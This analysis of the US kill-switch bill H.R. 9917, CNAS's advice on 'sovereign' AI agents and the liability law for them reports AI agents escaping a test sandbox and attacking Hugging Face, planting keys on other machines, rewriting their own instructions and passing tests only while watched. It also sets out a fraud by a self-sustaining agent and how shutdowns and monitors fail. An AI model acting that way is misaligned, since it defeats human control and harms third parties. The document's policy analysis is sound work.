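In late November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If that fails, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu will be in a stronger position by then, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Democrats will also control both chambers. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, but AI is one of the few subjects the parties cooperate on.

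Their cooperation has not yet produced a law. In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by the Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems. As introduced, another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, but a revised outline from November would let them keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu accepts federal rules as a minimum but would reject a bill that barred stricter state rules.

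### The bill in four situations

The bill works best for a hosted model and has less effect as copies of the weights move further from the developer.

| Situation | What the developer can stop | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| A model that customers use on the developer's machines | All of it | A duty to keep the switch working, and a government power to order its use |
| An agent loose on the internet, with its weights still at the developer | The agent, but not what it has left on other systems | The same for a model on sale, but perhaps nothing for one in testing |
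| Stolen weights | Only its own copies | An order that the thief's copy would not feel |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Only the copies it hosts | Duties for some large hosts, but none for most people who run the model |

The bill was written for hosted models. If a customer's agent, running on a model that passes both tests, started to interfere with a hospital's computers, the company could suspend only that customer's account. If the same fault appeared in thousands of accounts, the company could slow or stop the whole model. The difficulty, as in July, would be noticing the problem and deciding to act.

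An agent loose on the internet is just as easy to stop physically if the developer still has its weights. Hyperdimensional notes that there would have been quicker ways to stop OpenAI's agents than cutting the power. A shutdown wouldn't remove any keys or programs the agent had left on other people's machines, so someone would have to find those too.

The law might not apply even to the Hugging Face attack. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment, which hardly describes agents moving through another company's network. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode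 was part of a test. About one in twenty of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, so DHS might have had authority over only those.

Congress could close much of this gap by limiting the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. It would also have to extend the bill to models that a company uses only internally. The bill as written would let a company run its most capable and least tested model for months without being required to have a kill switch or report to the government.

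A shutdown order would not work against **stolen weights**, because the company could turn off its own servers but not the thief's copy. A shutdown might even make things worse, because customers who used the model to defend their systems would lose it while the thief kept it. The duty to preserve the weights and records could still help investigators recognise the stolen copy.

The bill does help a little before the weights leave the company. If a system gains unauthorised access to its own weights outside a test, that counts as a loss of control, and the government can order the company to act. But if a human hacker steals the weights, the definition of an incident doesn't clearly require the company to report it, even though an agent could later run on that copy just the same.

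The bill leaves DHS to decide how the shutdown requirement applies to downloaded copies of open-weight models. A large developer that also sells access to its open model could pass both tests, and would then need to be able to "shut down such technology". A requirement that covered only the developer's own servers would be easy to meet but would not affect copies elsewhere. No developer could shut down every copy, so requiring that would amount to banning large companies from releasing their biggest models with open weights.

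The duty could also fall on cloud companies that host somebody else's open model, but only if they earn $500 million a year from it. An agent could move to a smaller host or run on a machine it rents itself. A foreign developer with few American assets would have little reason to fear the fines. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Lieu arguing that the bill is urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. His bill can reach those models, but the sovereign agents that CNAS warns about would more plausibly start from open-weight models.

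### What CNAS recommends

Three of CNAS's recommendations concern what companies do before an agent escapes: isolated test sites, kill switches developed with government agencies, and safety frameworks that name sovereign agents. Hermes calls the test sites "air-gapped", meaning their computers are not connected to any outside network.

The summer's incidents support the test sites more strongly than any other recommendation. OpenAI's agents got out through the server they installed software from. At a properly isolated site, staff would have to carry in a copy of any software the agents needed. In Anthropic's case, a contractor forgot to disconnect something. Isolation would also protect against that mistake, provided the site had no outside connections at all.

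Isolation makes tests less realistic. An agent without internet access can't show whether it would open a cloud account or find paying customers, and imitation services may reveal to it that it is in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute restarted its testing with live monitoring and limited internet access, a compromise between isolation and realism. It would be sensible to test a new model in complete isolation first and give it limited access only if it behaves well there, though a model that recognises the test could behave well only until the test ends.

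Companies could fill some of the gaps in Lieu's bill by working with agencies on kill switches, because they could rehearse a shutdown together before they needed one. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find every running version of its research models, a delay that a rehearsal might have revealed in advance. Rehearsals wouldn't help with copies on other people's machines.

Safety frameworks are companies' written rules about which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given self-copying less weight in their frameworks, and naming sovereign agents in these frameworks would reverse that trend. It would also encourage companies to test abilities in combination, because a model might score modestly on copying itself, earning money and avoiding detection, and still do all three well enough to survive.

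A framework binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can change it. But a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so a test before release is its last chance to stop the model from spreading. The test matters less for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw if it turns out to be more capable than expected. CNAS's advice would therefore do the most good at companies that release open-weight models, but only if a bad result could delay a release.

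### The case against a big red button

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate about shutdown shows "how nontechnical various people are". He argues that AI systems can't yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring, Giella reports. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) makes a similar case for containment. The worry is that lawmakers will require a kill switch because it looks like a solution, and neglect the duller work of keeping agents contained.

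The July attack gives this some support. OpenAI had a working switch throughout but didn't understand what its agents were doing. Better monitoring and a better sandbox would have helped more than a second switch. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill from Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, comes closer to what Gates wants. It would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write standards for tracking agents, checking who built and runs them, and monitoring them in real time. People could also grant and withdraw an agent's access.

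But monitoring is of little use without a switch that lets somebody act on an alarm. Large companies already need most of these controls to deal with abusive customers and faulty updates, so the extra cost of keeping them ready for emergencies is probably small. Gates's point about today's systems is also a reason to act early, because if agents can't yet escape a shutdown, companies can still practise on systems that will shut down on command.

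The objection is stronger for open-weight models. Requiring a kill switch that cannot shut down downloaded copies could give people false confidence, and a government that wants to prevent such a model from running without control has to act before its release.

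## Who is liable for an agent that no one operates

Nobody can take back published weights or an agent that has already spread, but the prospect of paying for the damage might make people more careful about releasing either. CNAS wants Congress to "hold those who release sovereign agents liable for the harms that follow", as Hermes quotes the report. CNAS also asks lawmakers to require transparency and incident reports, which would help victims find out whom to sue.

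The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but legal experts say US law may not cover rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Hermes calls liability the one lever that has never failed and cites seat belts, a poor example because a federal safety standard required American carmakers to fit them from 1968. Carmakers are also easy to find, whereas someone who releases a sovereign agent may have hidden from the start.

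The word "release" is also unclear. Someone who starts an agent, gives it money and lets it go has plainly released it. A company whose agent escapes from a test may not have released it, and neither may the owner of a bankrupt online shop whose sales agent keeps running on its own. A developer that publishes weights releases a model, but somebody else turns the model into an agent. Congress would have to decide whether to include such developers, who are often the only people in the case with enough money to pay damages.

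### What a victim would have to prove

Most claims would start with negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that, in practice, AI developers are liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm.

A developer's negligence is hard to prove when the model is open-weight. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a well-established precaution, but others can remove that training cheaply. Keeping the weights private would have prevented this, but courts rarely treat a company as negligent merely for being in a risky business. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

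A developer could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do after rewriting its own instructions. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that courts shouldn't excuse developers just because the path to the harm was new or obscure. Courts already tend to ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and fraud is a foreseeable result of telling an agent to earn money however it can. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may even see an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

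Proving what caused a harm gets harder as an agent changes. After two years it may have switched to another developer's model and left its records on machines that no longer exist. California's courts faced a similar problem with DES, a pregnancy drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it. Many of them couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the state's supreme court let them claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. That was fair because the companies had all sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ much more.

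Under **product liability**, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, at least in principle. But courts have not settled whether a model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, the maker of a consumer chatbot app. A downloadable file of weights is less like an ordinary product than an app is. The traditional rule also covers only products that reach the user without substantial change, although a victim could argue that developers who publish weights expect people to change them.

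Both kinds of claim work better for injuries and damaged property than for lost money. Most states have some version of the economic loss rule, which generally stops a stranger from recovering purely financial losses through either kind of claim. The most likely early harm from a self-funding agent is fraud, which usually causes only financial loss.

Another approach would treat an agent like an employee and make the company that employs it pay for wrongs it commits at work. The Institute for Law and AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable this way only if the employee has committed a tort, a wrong that someone can sue over. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so it can't commit a tort. Giving agents legal duties would solve this problem for a company's own agents, but not for a sovereign agent, which has no employer.

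Criminal law has a similar difficulty with intent. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI told its agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not use this law for such a charge. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks companies can no longer claim ignorance now that several such attacks have happened.

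The law is much better suited to someone who deliberately releases a hacking agent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, even though he had not meant to cause damage, because the only intent the law required was to enter computers without permission. Victims can sue under the same law, but it bars claims over negligently designed software, and this protects model developers.

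### California against OpenAI

California avoided several of these problems when it sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires the state to show that it lost money. The state wants civil penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI remove the danger and change its practices. It isn't asking for compensation for Hugging Face.

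The complaint treats the agents' behaviour as the company's own. It refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, a German court took a similar view in June when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries because it considered them an expression of Google's own business.

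According to the state, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, which the state cites as evidence of poor monitoring. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and has answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. "Losing control" seems to include cases that ended when somebody turned the agents off, so the figure is not a count of agents still at large.

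The state bases its unfair competition claim partly on OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models securely and monitored them closely, which the state calls misleading. Transparency rules could therefore make companies easier to sue, because a court can compare a published safety promise with what the company did, but the rules could also lead companies to promise less.

This law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, which would hardly matter to it. Counting each user whom the company misled could make the total enormous. Court orders on how OpenAI tests its models might affect the company more than either penalty.

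The nuisance claim is less certain, because a public nuisance has to affect the community and OpenAI could argue that the attack hit one company and is over. The state argues that the danger continues with every new test. If that argument succeeds, a developer could also face a nuisance claim for publishing an open-weight model after its own tests showed that the model could sustain itself. In a similar case in 2017, a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint responsible for cleaning up homes, decades after they had sold the paint, because they had promoted it for home use despite knowing the danger. They later settled for $305 million.

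The case is still easier than one involving the agents that CNAS fears, because OpenAI owned the machines, kept records and has money. If a sovereign agent had copies on many owners' machines, there might be no single defendant to sue.

### Liability without fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is one of the main advocates of using liability to govern AI. In his late-October essay *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He has developed several remedies for these two problems in academic work published since 2024.

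One is *strict liability*, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. American courts already apply this to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and Weil would treat developing the most advanced AI the same way. A developer would then have to count the full expected damage when it decides whether to release a model. Under negligence, it only has to count the damage that reasonable precautions would prevent.

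Strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. If an agent did $1 trillion of damage, its developer would go bankrupt and most victims would get nothing, so the company has too little reason to prevent harm that large. Weil proposes adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose one kind of failure causes 100 small accidents for every trillion-dollar one. Adding $10 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the company bear the whole expected cost. Weil has also proposed compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check developers' precautions.

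The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Punitive damages of $10 billion for an accident with $10 million in compensation would be a thousand times the compensation. Congress could try to set such payments by statute, but companies would challenge them. Insurers also face a problem, which Douglas describes in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, because unpredictable failures make it hard to say what was foreseeable and what caused the harm.

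Liability is also a better remedy for some AI harms than for others. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, it suits AI because people can usually trace the harm, if imperfectly, to a particular system and to those who developed or deployed it. That argument is good for the July attack but much weaker for an agent that someone released anonymously and that has since changed its model.

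*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) also finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers. A developer has more influence than anyone over how a model behaves, but may have no dealings with the victim. Between them there may be a company that turned the model into an agent, a customer who instructed the agent, and a host. Each can blame the others, and the victim may not know which of them made the mistake.

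One way to deal with this is to decide in advance who pays. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* describes a workshop whose participants favoured this approach, for example through strict liability for each part of the system. If platforms had to pay, they would limit what agents can do and check who is using them, whereas customers who had to pay would adopt agents more cautiously.

Strict liability for open-weight models could have much the same side effect as a duty to shut down every copy. Developers with large assets might stop publishing weights, while those with no assets in the United States continue. The law might then change who publishes the models more than it reduces the number in circulation.

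### A hobbyist's agent, two years later

Suppose a hobbyist using a false name downloads an American company's open-weight model and turns it into an agent. The hobbyist gives it $5,000 in cryptocurrency, tells it to keep itself running, then loses interest. Over the next two years the agent moves between hosts, rewrites its instructions and switches to a newer open-weight model from a Chinese company. It then poses as a supplier and tricks a building firm into paying it $2 million.

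| Who | Could the firm sue successfully? | Could they pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the first model | Probably not, since the agent had stopped using that model | Yes |
| Developer of the newer model | Probably not, since it is hard to prove a defect and the firm lost only money | Yes, but a US judgment is hard to enforce in China |
| Hobbyist | Quite possibly, if anyone can find them | Probably very little |
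| Host | Only if it knew what the agent was doing, or ignored a clear warning | Yes |
| Payment service | Much the same as the host | Yes, and it may still hold some of the stolen money |

The time limit for suing usually runs from the harm or its discovery, not from the agent's release, so the two-year gap isn't the main problem. The **hobbyist** is the most blameworthy party but the least useful to sue. If the hobbyist has $50,000 and there is a 10% chance of identifying them, the expected payment is $5,000, or 0.25% of the loss. The CNAS proposal would make the legal claim clearer, but it wouldn't change the hobbyist's assets or the chance of identifying them. The Conficker worm's author was still unidentified in 2010 despite a large reward. A liability law might still deter people who planned to release an agent under their own names, perhaps as art or as a business.

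The **host** would be easier to find, but American courts are reluctant to hold companies liable for offering the same service to everyone. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their platforms. A host that knew nothing about the fraud would have a similar defence. That defence would be much weaker if another victim had reported the agent a month earlier and the host had kept taking the agent's money. The law therefore gives hosts some reason to act on complaints, but much less reason to look for such agents themselves. On the decentralised networks that Hu and Rong study, the firm might not find even one host to complain to.

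The **payment service** might be the most useful to the firm, even if the service did nothing wrong. A court can freeze money in an account, and under civil forfeiture the US government can bring a case against the money itself without first identifying its owner. Such cases have names like *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. The government can then return money to victims, so they can sometimes recover money from an AI agent even though nobody can sue it. This works only where a company can freeze the funds. If the agent has put them in a wallet whose only key is inside a sealed chip, nobody may be able to carry out a freeze order.

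The building firm would therefore probably have to rely on its own insurance, if that covers the fraud. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers an alternative. As D'Souza explains in *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI*, the stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for companies that take precautions, and the net is a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault.

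Only a compensation fund would help a firm defrauded by an agent that no one operates. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A levy on AI companies or cloud providers could do the same for victims of agents without an owner. But the firm would have to prove that an AI agent, not a person, had defrauded it, which may be impossible. It would also be odd to compensate the firm when the victim of an identical fraud by a human gets nothing. A fund would make more sense for injuries and large disasters than for ordinary theft.

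### Duties to report

The rules on incident reports would hardly apply to the hobbyist's agent either. Apollo Research counts California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, among the legal frameworks that address loss of control. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

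A loss of control counts as a critical incident under this law only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers catastrophes, including financial damage of more than $1 billion. The building firm's loss is far below that threshold. Even the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified, since it injured nobody. It might have fallen under a further category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception showed that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

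The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the exemptions for open-source models do not apply above that level. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, including serious harm to property.

The difference between the thresholds matters for open-weight models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 40 trillion tokens, for example, would take

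6 × 104 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That would put it above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Further training after this stage would raise the total.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to always assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, and 15 days to report serious harm to property. These rules come closest to addressing the problem CNAS describes. But a developer can report only what it learns about, and it receives no records from copies of its model on other people's machines. The hobbyist has no duty to report under the Act or the code, because running or lightly modifying a model doesn't make someone its developer.

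The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Nathaniel Moran, would add a national reporting rule for developers of the most advanced models. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, they would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. A developer might then have to report before release that a model could sustain itself. That report would help victims prove later that the developer knew of the danger, but this bill also puts the duty on developers.

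Hosts and payment companies are more likely than others to see the first signs of an agent that no one operates. American banks already have to report suspicious transactions to the government, usually within 30 days of noticing them. Large hosts could similarly be required to report customers that seem to be AI agents with no person behind them, and to keep those customers' records. This would produce many false alarms, but it might preserve the evidence before the agent moved elsewhere.
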